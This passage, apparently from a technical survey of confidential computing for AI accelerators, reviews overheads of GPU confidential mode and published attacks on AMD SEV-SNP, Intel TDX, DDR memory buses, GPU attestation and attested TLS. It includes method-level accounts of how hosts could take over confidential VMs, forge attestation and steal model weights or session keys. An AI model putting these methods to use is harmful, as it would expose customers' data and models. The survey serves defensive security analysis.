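Gu and colleagues attribute most of these gaps to the age of NVIDIA's software. NVIDIA added confidential mode to a driver that already had many separate ways of moving data, and its engineers have to update each of them individually. The team recommends that NVIDIA:

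- encrypt the headers and pointers as well as the contents of GSP calls;
- encrypt SEC2's queue information and completion signals;
- make GSP calls take a constant time, or add random delays.

The first of these looks like a change to software and firmware. The second may be harder, because SEC2 on the H100 cannot encrypt its own signals. Newer drivers already have two keys for erasing memory, one of which is not yet in use. The researchers speculate that NVIDIA may eventually use the unused key to encrypt the erasure commands.

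They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team before publication, but their paper does not mention a reply or a fix.

None of the leaks exposed a customer's weights or prompts. This is encouraging but does not prove isolation, because the team could not inspect the firmware or most of CUDA and did not try to build working attacks from the weaknesses. A later driver could also close these gaps or open new ones.

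Servers with several GPUs give the host more to control. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested a server with eight NVIDIA B300 (Blackwell) GPUs, which the host can divide among several confidential VMs. When two VMs had two GPUs each, each VM saw only its own pair. But the host runs the software that sets up the switches between the GPUs, and attestation does not cover that software or the switches' routing tables. Encryption on the links should keep misdirected data unreadable, though Yin and Wang did not test this.

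### Why computation stays fast and transfers slow down

Computation slows very little, because data inside the protected region is in plaintext. On a B300, Yin and Wang measured 1,574 trillion operations per second for matrix multiplication with confidential mode off and 1,570 trillion with it on, a difference of 0.2%. A test of the GPU's own memory slowed by about 9%.

Transfers slow down much more, because the CPU encrypts or decrypts everything that passes through the staging buffer. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives NVIDIA's early figure as about 4 GB per second. Later measurements are higher but still far below normal speed. *PipeLLM* (Tan, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports 5.8 GB per second on an H100, compared with 55.3 GB per second with the mode off. Yin and Wang measured 11.3 GB per second on a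 B300, compared with 55.5 GB per second.

One cause is that the CPU does little of this work in parallel. Asad and Grunseid (2026) found in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that only about one CPU core at a time handled encryption for each B200, another Blackwell GPU. A single core could encrypt at most 13.9 GB per second, and more threads did not help. Yin and Wang got past this limit by opening several CUDA contexts, each with its own secure channel. On an RTX Pro 6000, 24 contexts together reached about 35 GB per second.

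Confidential mode also adds a fixed delay to each command, however little data it carries. On the B200, submitting one GPU program took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 microseconds in confidential mode. This matters for language models, which may need hundreds of submissions to produce each token.

The mode has smaller drawbacks too. It reserves 700 MB of a B200's memory. It also restricts the GPU's fine-grained timers and disables detailed profiling, so developers have fewer tools for finding out why a program is slow.

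### The time to load a model

The minimum time to load a model is its size divided by the transfer rate. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, takes up 59 GiB in the version Yin and Wang used, or about 63.4 GB. With the rates they measured on the B300:

- Confidential mode off: 63.4 GB ÷ 55.5 GB per second = 1.1 seconds
- Confidential mode on: 63.4 GB ÷ 11.3 GB per second = 5.6 seconds

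At the early rate of 4 GB per second, the transfer would have taken about 16 seconds, which is still a small delay for a server that loads a model once and runs it for days.

Actual loading can take much longer. With the standard loader in vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, GPT-OSS-120B took 287 seconds to load in confidential mode. The calculation suggests that encrypted transfer at the measured rate accounts for only about six of those seconds. Yin and Wang cut the total to 8.4 seconds with a loader that prepares several CUDA contexts in advance and sends the weights through them in parallel. They call the difference a 34-fold slowdown, but both times were measured in confidential mode. Without a loading time for normal mode, we can't tell how much of the 287 seconds was due to the protection.

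### Serving a model that fits in GPU memory

Once the weights are on the GPU, only prompts, answers and commands need to move between the CPU and the GPU. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports an overhead below 7% for most typical queries, and close to zero for larger models and longer texts.

Later studies found that the slowdown depends heavily on the software. Serving programs usually save time by copying the latest tokens to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next ones. In confidential mode, the CPU has to wait for the copy to finish, so the two steps no longer overlap and the GPU sits idle between steps. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 34 to 39% for an 8-billion-parameter model on an unmodified version of SGLang, another serving program. After they moved the copying to a separate CPU thread and made a few related changes, a 72-billion-parameter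 model ran within 1% of its normal speed in most tests, although it was still 6.5% slower with one combination of long prompts and long answers.

Yin and Wang found the same problem in vLLM on the B300. Confidential mode reduced throughput from 4,522 to 3,550 tokens per second. Changing a single setting to turn off the overlap raised it to 4,104, though the same change would have slowed a GPU in normal mode.

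Performance losses varied widely in the other serving tests. In one group, throughput fell by 1% under light load and by up to 28% for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. In another, the model GLM-4.7-Flash slowed by a factor of 1.3 to 2.4, depending on how many requests it handled at once. The reported relative loss also grows as GPUs get faster, from about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 to 26% on a B300. This is plausible, because a faster GPU spends less time computing but waits just as long for transfers. However, the two machines ran different versions of vLLM, and most of the B300 figures come from single runs.

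A cloud customer who uses standard software may see a slowdown somewhere in between. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, rented an H100 on Google Cloud and tested two models. Confidential mode increased the wait for the first token by 22% for Mistral-7B and 28% for Qwen3-30B. Throughput fell by 15% and 17%, respectively. The paper gives 18% and 21% because it divides the difference by the slower figure. The larger model also reached its limit with fewer simultaneous requests. The team advises customers to plan for 15 to 25% more capacity. They could not say which part of the system caused the slowdown because they did no low-level profiling.

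NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026) advertises 98% of normal performance. Asad and Grunseid's best results support this for well-tuned systems. A 229-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model lost about 3% when split across eight B200s and 1.5% across four. The same eight-GPU system lost 14% when answers were only 256 tokens long, because encrypted traffic between the GPUs took up more of the total time. Buyers therefore need to know which software and workload a performance figure refers to.

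None of these benchmarks tests whether the protection works. Asad and Grunseid state that they assume it does, and Wang, Waqas and Smith ran their tests with Secure Boot turned off.

### PipeLLM and models that do not fit

Isolation reduces performance much more when data has to keep moving between the GPU and the VM. This happens when a model is larger than the GPU's memory, or when the server runs out of room for the KV cache, the intermediate results a language model stores for each token. Tan and colleagues found that confidential mode cut throughput by 83 to 88% for models too large for an H100's memory. For a 30-billion-parameter model that fitted but had to swap out its KV cache, performance fell by 33 to 53%.

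PipeLLM, their solution, encrypts data before the GPU needs it. This is possible because serving programs move data in a regular order, for example one layer of the model after another. PipeLLM works in three steps:

1. It predicts which blocks of data the program will send next.
2. While the GPU is still computing, it encrypts those blocks with the counter values that it expects the transfers to use.
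3. When the program asks for a block, PipeLLM checks its prediction and copies the ready-made ciphertext to the staging buffer.

The second step is difficult because the H100 rejects any message that does not match its current counter. Suppose PipeLLM has encrypted blocks A, B and C for counter values 1, 2 and 3, but the program requests C and then A. PipeLLM holds C back and sends A with value 1. It then discards the ciphertext for B, sends a one-byte dummy message to use up value 2, and sends C with value 3.

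PipeLLM reduced the loss to less than 20% for the oversized models and to 5–14% for the 30-billion-parameter model. It needs no new hardware or changes to the serving program. In one test, performance fell by only 8% when every prediction of the order was wrong. Most of the remaining loss came from the copy, which reached only about 40 GB per second even when the CPU had finished encrypting in advance.

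The faster design creates a new leak because the host can see the dummy messages, which reveal when the server is swapping data and how often the predictions fail. Tan and colleagues say the security implications are unclear. They rejected a simpler approach, encrypting each block once and reusing the ciphertext, because the host could recognise repeated blocks and might be able to replay old ones.

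Switching between models causes a similar slowdown. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested several language models taking turns on one H100. Throughput was 45 to 70% higher with confidential mode off, so the mode reduced it by roughly 31 to 41%. Customers can avoid these losses by choosing a GPU with enough memory and keeping the same model loaded.

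### Training across several GPUs

In training, GPUs that each hold a copy of the model must regularly combine their results. They often do this with an all-reduce, in which they pass partial sums around a ring until every GPU has the total. If the links between GPUs are untrusted, each GPU has to encrypt what it sends and decrypt what it receives at every step.

Lee and colleagues calculated how quickly the number of cryptographic operations grows. With *n* GPUs, one all-reduce takes 2(*n* − 1) steps, and each GPU encrypts once and decrypts once per step. If a round of training needs *k* all-reduces, each GPU performs 4*k*(*n* − 1) cryptographic operations. GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019, needed 142 all-reduces per round, so with four GPUs, each GPU performed 4 × 142 × 3 = 1,704 operations per round.

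In tests on four GPUs, encryption made training 8.7 times slower on average and 41.6 times slower for GPT-2-XL. Sending results in fewer, larger messages reduced the GPT-2-XL slowdown to about three times.

NVIDIA had not released a suitable driver, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption programs and ran them on the GPUs' ordinary compute units. These figures therefore do not describe a shipped product. Hopper's Protected PCIe mode avoids the encryption overhead by leaving the links between GPUs unencrypted.

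With Blackwell's encryption hardware, the slowdown is far smaller. Asad and Grunseid trained two models on eight B200s. With encryption on, a training round took 13% longer for a dense model with 41 billion parameters and 11% longer for a mixture-of-experts model of similar size. When the dense model used 8-bit numbers, encryption made each round 24% longer, because computation became faster while the encrypted traffic did not. In a separate test on four GPUs, all-reduce speed fell from 185 to 156 GB per second, a drop of 16%, although the paper lists it as 10%.

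### Direct trusted DMA

Direct trusted DMA through TDISP should make transfers faster by removing the staging buffer, but neither of the 2026 Blackwell studies measured it. Asad and Grunseid write that hardware and driver support for it was not yet shipping for their system. They expect TDISP to also allow direct transfers between network cards and GPUs.

Tan and colleagues question whether the CPU's encryption hardware could keep up. A standard H100 server has eight GPUs and two CPUs, so each CPU would have to serve four GPUs. At the normal rate of about 55 GB per second per GPU, each CPU would have to handle about 220 GB per second in one direction alone.

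## Attack experiments by privileged software

Independent tests of the H100 found information leaking around its protected region but no way for a host to read what is inside. A hostile host can instead try to take over the confidential VM that controls the GPU. In 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published four attacks that take over confidential VMs on AMD server processors without touching the memory chips or wiring.

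### Why the confidential VM is the weak point

Gu and colleagues noted that the VM holds the customer's data in plaintext before it reaches the GPU and has full rights to configure the GPU. The VM also holds the session keys for its channels to the GPU.

The GPU cannot independently identify the customer, so it accepts commands that carry the right key or signature. A host that controls the VM can send commands as if it were the customer, and the GPU's firewalls will let them through.

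The GPU cannot compensate for a weak VM, because only the CPU protects the VM. On AMD processors, that protection is SEV-SNP.

### The network inside the processor

All four attacks target the Infinity Fabric, the network inside AMD's processors. One part carries reads and writes between the CPU cores, memory and devices. Another, the control network, holds the settings of each component on the chip.

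The AMD Secure Processor, which the ETH Zurich papers call the Platform Security Processor, depends on this network. It prepares the reverse map table (the record of who owns each page of memory), turns on the IOMMU's ownership checks and signs the VMs' attestation reports. For these tasks it has to read and write main memory, and it assumes the network delivers each request to the right place.

On an ordinary server, the boot firmware and hypervisor configure the interconnect, which is harmless because both are trusted. SEV-SNP treats both as hostile, but *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)*, from ETH Zurich, explains that they could still change parts of the interconnect's configuration. The ownership checks relied on correct routing, which the host could alter.

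### Fabricked: writes that never arrive

When a server turns on SEV-SNP, the security processor writes the first entries of the reverse map table into main memory. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) stopped those writes from reaching memory. They found that the network checked the security processor's requests against the routing rules for devices before it checked the rules for memory. The host could not change the memory rules, but altered boot firmware could leave the device rules open to change.

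The startup finished without an error, and the table kept whatever the host had written there. Because the table's entries also protect the table itself, a host that controlled the first entries could keep rewriting it.

The team's first use of this power was to turn on a debug mode, in which the security processor decrypts a VM's memory at the host's request. A VM's debug setting is fixed when the VM starts and appears in the attestation report, so a customer would normally notice if it were on. The team avoided this by changing the setting after attestation. Because the setting is encrypted, the host could only scramble it and check the result, with a 50% chance of success on each try. Over 1,006 experiments, this took an average of about two tries and 1.59 milliseconds, and the VM could not detect the failed tries.

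The second attack forged attestation. The team gave an altered VM the recorded measurement of a harmless one, and every time, the security processor signed a report that described the harmless VM.

### BreakFAST: a trusted processor does the host's work

The BreakFAST attack requires control of the hypervisor but no changes to the boot firmware. CPU cores cannot write to the most sensitive settings on the control network, but the security processor can. It also reads and writes memory on the hypervisor's behalf, after checking that the addresses are safe. Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde (2026), in *BREAKFAST*, redirected these writes to the chip's own settings while the addresses still passed the security processor's checks as ordinary memory. This is a confused deputy attack, in which an attacker misuses a privileged component.

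The team used it to turn off the IOMMU's SEV-SNP ownership checks, which exist to stop host-controlled devices from accessing protected memory by DMA. An ordinary graphics card under the host's control, a GeForce RTX 3080, could then read and write that memory.

Turning off the checks took about 133 milliseconds and had to be done once per boot. After that, enabling debug mode on a VM took between 1 and 25 milliseconds, with an average of 3.2, and succeeded in all 100,000 trials. Forging the measurement in an attestation report took about 1.1 milliseconds and also worked every time.

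The hypervisor pauses the VM during the attack and restores the original setting afterwards, so even a second attestation report would look normal to the customer. Giersfeld and colleagues call the attack practically undetectable, apart from pauses that also happen in normal operation.

### Staleus: two views of the same memory

Processors keep recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories close to the cores. When another component reads the same address, the hardware normally checks the caches first to return the latest value. In *STALEUS*, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) found that a hypervisor could turn this check off for the security processor.

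The security processor and the CPU cores could then read different values at the same address. The host could hide an update from the security processor, or later overwrite what the security processor had written. In a VM that had already passed attestation, Schlüter and Shinde enabled debug mode, injected their own code and biased the Linux kernel's random number generator.

### Mior: a graphics card posing as memory

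Mior attacks the same startup step as Fabricked. According to Mior, the security processor probably reads some values back to check that they arrived, so writes that never arrived would reveal the attack. The attack therefore redirected the security processor's traffic to a graphics card under the attacker's control, which could return the expected values. The startup appeared to succeed, but part of the real table had never been filled in.

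*Mior* (2026) describes the attack as software-only, although it requires a PCIe device that the host controls, which a GPU server is likely to have. The researchers also modified the boot firmware to leave the routing settings unlocked.

According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the team could again read and change a VM's memory and forge its attestation. Both attacks worked with ciphertext hiding turned on. This optional feature stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a VM's memory.

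| Attack | What the host must control | AMD processors tested | Success | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | Hypervisor and boot firmware | Zen 5 | Debug mode in about two tries on average; attestation forged every time | Flaw acknowledged (CVE-2025-54510) and fixed |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | 100,000 of 100,000 | Security advisory (CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972) |
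| Staleus | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and Zen 5 | 100% | Flaw acknowledged (CVE-2025-54509) |
| Mior | Hypervisor, boot firmware and a PCIe device | One Zen 5 chip | 1,000 of 1,000 | Firmware dated August 2026, with a further update planned for December |

### Who could carry out these attacks

The second column of the table separates two kinds of privileged host. An intruder who has taken over the hypervisor could use BreakFAST or Staleus on a vulnerable machine. Fabricked and Mior also require altered boot firmware, and some motherboards accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. This restriction may stop an intruder but offers little protection from a dishonest cloud provider, because large providers often design their own boards. SEV-SNP doesn't use these signature checks.

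The Fabricked team tested their attack on a motherboard that accepts custom firmware. They did not try it on a rented cloud machine, because providers restrict firmware changes and a mistake could have disabled the machine. Neither they nor the Mior team had a suitable board for Zen 3 or Zen 4, AMD's two previous generations, so those processors are untested against both attacks and may be vulnerable.

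### Skyfall: a leak without tampering

A fifth attack, published in the same week as Mior, recovers part of a VM's saved state without changing the tables or routing. A team from ETH Zurich and Google found that this state stays in the processor's cache when a hypervisor deliberately makes the VM fail to start. The hypervisor can then recover it through a group of timing flaws that AMD first disclosed in July 2025. *SKYFALL* reports that the method also exposes decrypted updates to the processor's microcode.

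The team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test VM after changing the VM's kernel to pause while the key was in the processor's registers. A real attacker would have to step through the VM's execution to reach the same moment, which the team considers possible with an existing technique. AMD lists new microcode for Skyfall, also dated August 2026, and The Hacker News reported that server makers would receive the accompanying platform firmware in November.

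### Intel TDX for comparison

The four attacks on the Infinity Fabric are specific to AMD's design. Intel's TDX is based on protected software running on the main CPU rather than on a security processor like AMD's. Giersfeld and colleagues could not determine whether a hostile host could misroute requests inside an Intel processor.

This is partly because outsiders cannot examine Intel's design. Schlüter and colleagues considered Intel first but gave up because its checks on the internal network are proprietary and undocumented. They cite a review by Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws. The team considered hostile boot firmware on TDX and found no weakness, but complained about the lack of specifications and source code. The lack of an attack like Fabricked on Intel is therefore weak evidence that Intel's design is stronger.

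TDX has also been vulnerable to software attacks. In 2024, another ETH Zurich project, Heckler, used a hostile hypervisor to inject false interrupts, the signals that make a processor stop and handle an event. The false interrupts changed data and the order of execution inside the VM. SecurityWeek's *Confidential VMs Hacked via New Ahoi Attacks* lists both SEV-SNP and TDX as targets.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026), a more recent attack on TDX, has the same consequences as the AMD attacks. It puts a confidential VM into debug mode and forges its attestation reports, but it is a physical attack because it requires a device on the memory bus.

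### What follows for an attached GPU

The experiments on AMD processors demonstrated control over VMs. In BreakFAST and Mior, the attacker used the graphics card against a VM, not against a GPU in confidential mode. The consequences for an attached H100 are inferences from NVIDIA's design, but most need few extra assumptions.

With debug mode on, the host can read the VM's memory and could copy the weights while the VM prepares to send them to the GPU. Timing this would not be difficult, since sending a 63 GB model to a B300 in confidential mode takes several seconds, while enabling debug mode takes a few milliseconds. If the VM had already erased its copy of the weights, the host could instead take the session keys and decrypt later prompts and answers in the staging buffer.

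The host can also write to the VM's memory, so it could change the GPU driver to make the GPU send the weights back out. The copy engine would encrypt them as usual, but with a key that the host had already taken, so the host would get the model even if every barrier on the GPU worked correctly. This step is more speculative, because an attacker would have to find and modify the right parts of a running driver.

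Forged attestation is simpler to exploit. The host could start its own altered VM, attach a genuine H100 and present a forged report that describes the customer's software. The GPU's own report would pass its check, since nobody has tampered with the GPU. A customer who relied on these two reports would send the attacker the key to the weights.

Staleus suggests another attack. If the host could bias the VM's random number generator enough to predict the VM's secret number in the key exchange with the GPU, it could calculate the session keys itself. Skyfall might also expose keys, because the CPU encrypts each transfer and probably holds key material in its registers while doing so.

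Direct trusted DMA would still depend on the CPU. AMD's version relies on the IOMMU and the reverse map table, whose protections these attacks disabled or corrupted. Giersfeld and colleagues did not test a system with direct trusted DMA, so it is unclear whether its additional tables would have stopped the attacks.

### From the GPU to the host

Attacks can also go from the GPU to the host. In GPUBreach and GPUThor, both from 2026, a program running on a GPU caused memory errors that led to control of the host. An attacker who began with an ordinary user program could thus gain the powers of a privileged host.

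Confidential mode already assumes that the host is hostile, so this alone does not expose a protected model. But an attacker could use it as the starting point for BreakFAST or Staleus. In principle, one customer on a shared server could go from a GPU program to the hypervisor and then into another customer's confidential VM, though this chain is an inference from separate experiments.

Two common defences can help against such attacks, but neither guarantees protection. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with the data, so the hardware can usually repair a single wrong bit and detect some larger errors. An IOMMU restricts the GPU's access to host memory, but Thunderclap showed that a device can still attack a driver through the pages they share.

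In confidential mode, the GPU driver runs inside the VM, so a GPU program that could attack the driver might take over that VM. This would matter most for a service that runs several customers' GPU code in one VM, because one customer could reach the others' data without controlling the host.

### Patches

AMD accepts that these attacks are within SEV-SNP's threat model and has responded to each of them. But three attacks have now corrupted the same structure, the reverse map table, each by a different method. Schlüter and Shinde's *RMPocalypse* (2025) did so during startup on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5, followed by Fabricked and then Mior. The Mior team says the flaw it found is unrelated to Fabricked and to the fix for it.

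Fixes also take a long time to reach customers. The researchers reported BreakFAST to AMD on 26 September 2025, and both sides agreed to keep it secret until 12 May 2026, according to the project page, *BreakFAST* (2026). Fixing Mior requires new firmware for the security processor as well as platform firmware, which AMD planned to send to server makers in December 2026. The server makers then have to release their own updates.

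The last step depends on the host's owner, whom the customer does not trust, to install the update. Schlüter and colleagues point out that disclosure raises a related problem, because to fix a flaw, cloud providers must learn about it before their customers do, but in this threat model the provider may be the attacker. The Fabricked team told only AMD and left it to coordinate with the others.

A customer can refuse to send secrets to a machine whose attestation report shows old firmware. The forgeries in these experiments replaced the measurement of the VM's software. If the firmware version in the report remains accurate, this check should still work, but the customer has to know which version contains the fix and require it.

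### Redesigning the processor

The ETH Zurich researchers regard individual patches as a stopgap and propose changes to the design:

- *Lock the routing before any untrusted code runs.* The security processor should confirm the lock, or set it itself, and then rebuild its map of which addresses lead to memory.
- *Use less privilege.* The security processor should not use its highest privileges for routine requests from the hypervisor. A misdirected write would then be refused, just as the same write from a CPU core is.
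- *Make the network respect the label on each request.* The security processor already marks these requests as meant for memory, but the network still sent them to devices.

The first change could probably be made in firmware. Schlüter and colleagues could not tell whether the third would require a new generation of processors or only require a component to pass on a bit that it currently drops. Giersfeld and colleagues could not test any of their proposals because only AMD can change the parts involved.

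Even then, it would be hard to show that no similar flaw remained. According to the group's overview, the network's configuration is spread over dozens of interacting components, too many to test exhaustively or verify formally at full scale.

### Leaving the CPU out

These attacks are the best evidence so far for building accelerators that do not trust the CPU, such as ITX and GuardAIn. With either design, a host that had completely broken SEV-SNP would still find only encrypted weights in the server's memory and would have no privileged VM to impersonate.

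AMD's security processor is a dedicated chip component with its own memory and signed firmware, much like the controllers that protect accelerators. It failed because it shared an internal network with the host, and the host could change where the processor's requests went. Designers of an accelerator that manages its own keys have to ensure that no register the host can write to can redirect the security controller's reads and writes, including registers that nobody thought of as security settings.

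Outsiders cannot yet confirm this for NVIDIA's GPUs, because the scan of the H100's control registers tested only reads. BreakFAST depended on undocumented components whose purpose the researchers had to work out by experiment. A similar study of the H100's writable registers would be a more demanding test of its isolation than any published so far.

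## Attack experiments with physical access or relayed attestation

Firmware updates can fix the flaws that let software take over a confidential VM, but they do much less to protect the connection between a CPU and its memory modules, which anyone who opens the server can reach. In 2024 and 2025, researchers published four attacks on this connection in Intel and AMD servers, using equipment that cost from about $10 to just under $1,000. TEE.fail, the most important of the four for accelerators, ran GPU work with no protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation.

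### How encrypted memory gave up a key

A probe on the wires to a confidential VM's memory captures only ciphertext, but the encryption on current servers is deterministic. Its output depends on the data, the key and the physical address, so writing the same data to the same address produces the same ciphertext every time. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) identifies this determinism as a major root cause of both TEE.fail and a related attack, Battering RAM.

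An eavesdropper can't decrypt such a block but can recognise it when it appears again. Suppose a program always stores either a 0 or a 1 at a certain address. Someone who has seen the ciphertext for each can identify every later value by watching the wires. This works only if there are few possible values. Model weights should be fairly safe from this attack, because a 16-byte block holds eight 16-bit weights, which have far too many possible combinations to list. Secret keys are more exposed, because some signing software handles them a few bits at a time.

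To make an elliptic-curve signature, such software first calculates a small table of values. It then works through a secret number in short chunks and fetches the table entry for each chunk. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues recorded the ciphertext of each entry as the program filled the table, then matched it with the later fetches. Each match revealed a few bits of the secret number, and a single signature was enough to recover an Intel attestation key.

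Intel's older SGX for PCs varied the encryption on every write, which prevented this kind of attack, but it supported only 512 MB of encrypted memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel dropped that protection from the server version to support up to 1 TB. Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change the encryption hardware, so servers already in use will stay vulnerable.

### The keys TEE.fail obtained

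The team tested fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 servers with DDR5 memory. Earlier research had put the cost of a memory probe at around $170,000, but theirs cost under $1,000 because they used secondhand parts.

Attestation for both Intel SGX and TDX depends on one Intel-signed enclave. The team extracted that enclave's signing key from a machine with Intel's highest trust status, "UpToDate". They could then sign a report describing any software on any computer. In *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, Dan Goodin of Ars Technica reported that even another manufacturer's CPU could use the key to pass as a protected Intel one.

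The AMD result was narrower because the team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL running inside a confidential VM but did not obtain AMD's attestation key. Sakurai notes that attestation keys can be stolen this way on SGX and TDX because they are held in main memory. The AMD attack succeeded despite ciphertext hiding, which restricts the hypervisor but not a probe.

Protecting the attestation key alone would not be enough. In another test, Chuang and colleagues extracted a Diffie-Hellman private key from an SGX enclave that belonged to a blockchain network. A confidential VM uses the same kind of key to agree on session keys with an H100. An owner who extracted it might be able to decrypt everything in the staging buffer, though the team did not try this.

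### Three related attacks

BadRAM, the earliest of the four attacks, needs no probe. According to heise online's *BadRAM*, the researchers altered the configuration chip on a memory module, and AMD's processors gave attackers more options than Intel's. Both companies responded with software fixes.

Some of the same researchers then built Battering RAM to show that the hardware was still exposed. Their device sits between the memory and the motherboard. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it can later begin redirecting protected addresses "with just a flip of a switch," which lets the attacker corrupt or replay encrypted data. The group behind TEE.fail also developed WireTap, which used the same method as TEE.fail on older memory. According to Underhill (2025) in *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*, WireTap extracts cryptographic keys directly from memory traffic.

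| Attack | Where it works | Equipment cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Configuration chip on the memory module | About $10 | Broke AMD's protection; since fixed in software |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 connection, reading only | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 connection, redirecting addresses | Under €50 | Read and write access to SGX memory; SEV-SNP also affected |
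| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 connection, reading only | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation key for SGX and TDX; signing keys from an AMD confidential VM |

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, reports that WireTap takes under 45 minutes and TEE.fail about 15 minutes. The TEE.fail team forged a TDX report with nonsensical measurements, and it still passed at the highest trust level.

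Intel (2025) recommends an integrity-checking mode of its memory encryption, available on fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors. This mode can help against attacks that redirect addresses, such as Battering RAM, but it would not stop a probe that only reads.

### A GPU report from another computer

Chuang and colleagues next tested dstack, software from Phala Network that runs applications in TDX confidential VMs. A customer of a dstack service receives a CPU report and a GPU report. The team forged the CPU report with the stolen Intel key and took the GPU report from a GPU in a different computer. Both reports passed verification. The team then ran a notebook program and a chat interface for a language model without any TEE protection.

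The attack misrepresented where the work ran, so a customer who trusted the two reports would have sent prompts or weights to a machine whose owner could read them. Nobody read the memory of the GPU that supplied the report, and none of that GPU's defences failed.

Goodin attributes this to NVIDIA's design, which doesn't tie a GPU's report to the VM using the GPU. The verifier's random number doesn't prevent the attack, because an attacker can forward it to any genuine GPU and return that GPU's response.

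Normally, the confidential VM is supposed to prevent this. In *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for protected AI services, a verifier inside the VM challenges the GPU. A VM that follows the protocol will challenge the GPU it actually uses, so the remote customer relies on the VM's result. If the CPU report is forged, there may be no confidential VM.

One remedy is to put the GPU's report inside the CPU's. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that does this, so that Intel's signature covers both reports. Its VMs also repeat the check about every 72 minutes. This should stop an attacker from pairing a genuine CPU report with somebody else's GPU report. It would not stop TEE.fail, because an attacker with the Intel key can sign a CPU report containing any GPU report.

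NVIDIA could instead include the VM's identity in the GPU's own report. The attacker would then need a real GPU connected to the fake VM, which would make the attack more expensive. But the weights would still pass through the fake VM, so the attacker would get them. The loss of confidentiality came from the stolen Intel key, and the missing link between CPU and GPU made the deception easier. Encrypting the weights with a key that only the accelerator holds, as ITX and GuardAIn do, would be a stronger defence.

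### Relaying a report over the network

An attacker may be able to direct a customer to the wrong machine without breaking into any hardware. Customers usually reach a confidential VM through TLS, the protocol that secures websites. *Attested TLS* adds an attestation report to the connection. The customer needs to know that the report describes the machine at the other end.

Each report has a field that the VM can fill with a value of its choice. Designers use it to bind the report to the connection, usually during the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two sides agree on keys. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, examined seven ways of doing this with ProVerif, a tool that searches mathematical models of protocols for attacks. Four used a single value:

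- the random number in the client's first TLS message
- a separate random number that the client sends for attestation
- the "early exporter", a value calculated from the client's first message
- the server's public key

The other three combined the attestation number with the exporter, with the public key, or with both. None of the seven stopped relaying.

In the simplest relay attack, a customer connects to an attacker's server and sends it a random number. The attacker forwards the number to a genuine confidential VM, which returns a signed report containing it. The attacker passes the report back, and the customer accepts it and starts sending prompts to the attacker.

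Binding the report to the server's public key makes the attack harder, because the attacker also needs the matching private key. Sardar (2026) points out in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS* that a bug could leak the private key, or that someone outside the VM might have it because they supplied it. Sardar sees the underlying problem as binding the report to a server that has not yet proved its identity. None of the seven values includes a secret known only to the two ends of the connection.

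The affected systems include Meta's Private Processing, Contrast from Edgeless Systems, Cocos AI and a proof of concept from the Confidential Computing Consortium. The security firm Trail of Bits had already reviewed Meta's design extensively, but without formal methods. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-33697, with a severity of 7.5 out of 10.

Several developers have since abandoned the approach. In July 2026, the consortium's code was archived and one draft internet standard was withdrawn. Privasys, another affected developer, switched to a different method in September. That month, Sardar and colleagues wrote that Contrast and Meta's system remained vulnerable.

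They recommend *post-handshake attestation*, in which the client asks for a report bound to the connection's final keys after the connection is set up. The client can repeat the check later on the same connection. Sardar knows of no attacks on this method, but it requires changes to the applications that use it. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a way to bind reports to the current connection without changing the service.

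Anjuna's *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, a response from a confidential computing company, accepts the findings but objects to headlines that called the whole technology broken. It attributes the flaw to one way of building the protocol, not to the hardware or attestation itself. This distinction is fair, and it means developers can fix the flaw in software. But better binding does not stop an attacker with a stolen attestation key, who can sign a new report for each connection.

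Sakurai disagrees with Sardar and colleagues about how easily an attacker could get the server's private key. Setting aside software bugs, Sakurai argues that the stronger bindings would force the attacker to use a physical attack, so proof that the machine is in a safe place would also prevent relaying. Sardar and colleagues argue that the attacks work without physical access, and note that poor random numbers could make a key predictable. They cite a flaw in AMD's Zen 5 processors, which could return insufficiently random values while signalling success.

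Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, found a separate *diversion* attack, which sends the customer to a different server. Some protocols replace the server's ordinary certificate with attestation evidence, which shows what the server is running but not that it is the server the customer wanted. According to Sakurai, this is dangerous only if the other server is somewhere an attacker can tamper with it. After TEE.fail, that could be anywhere someone has a suitable server and a cheap probe.

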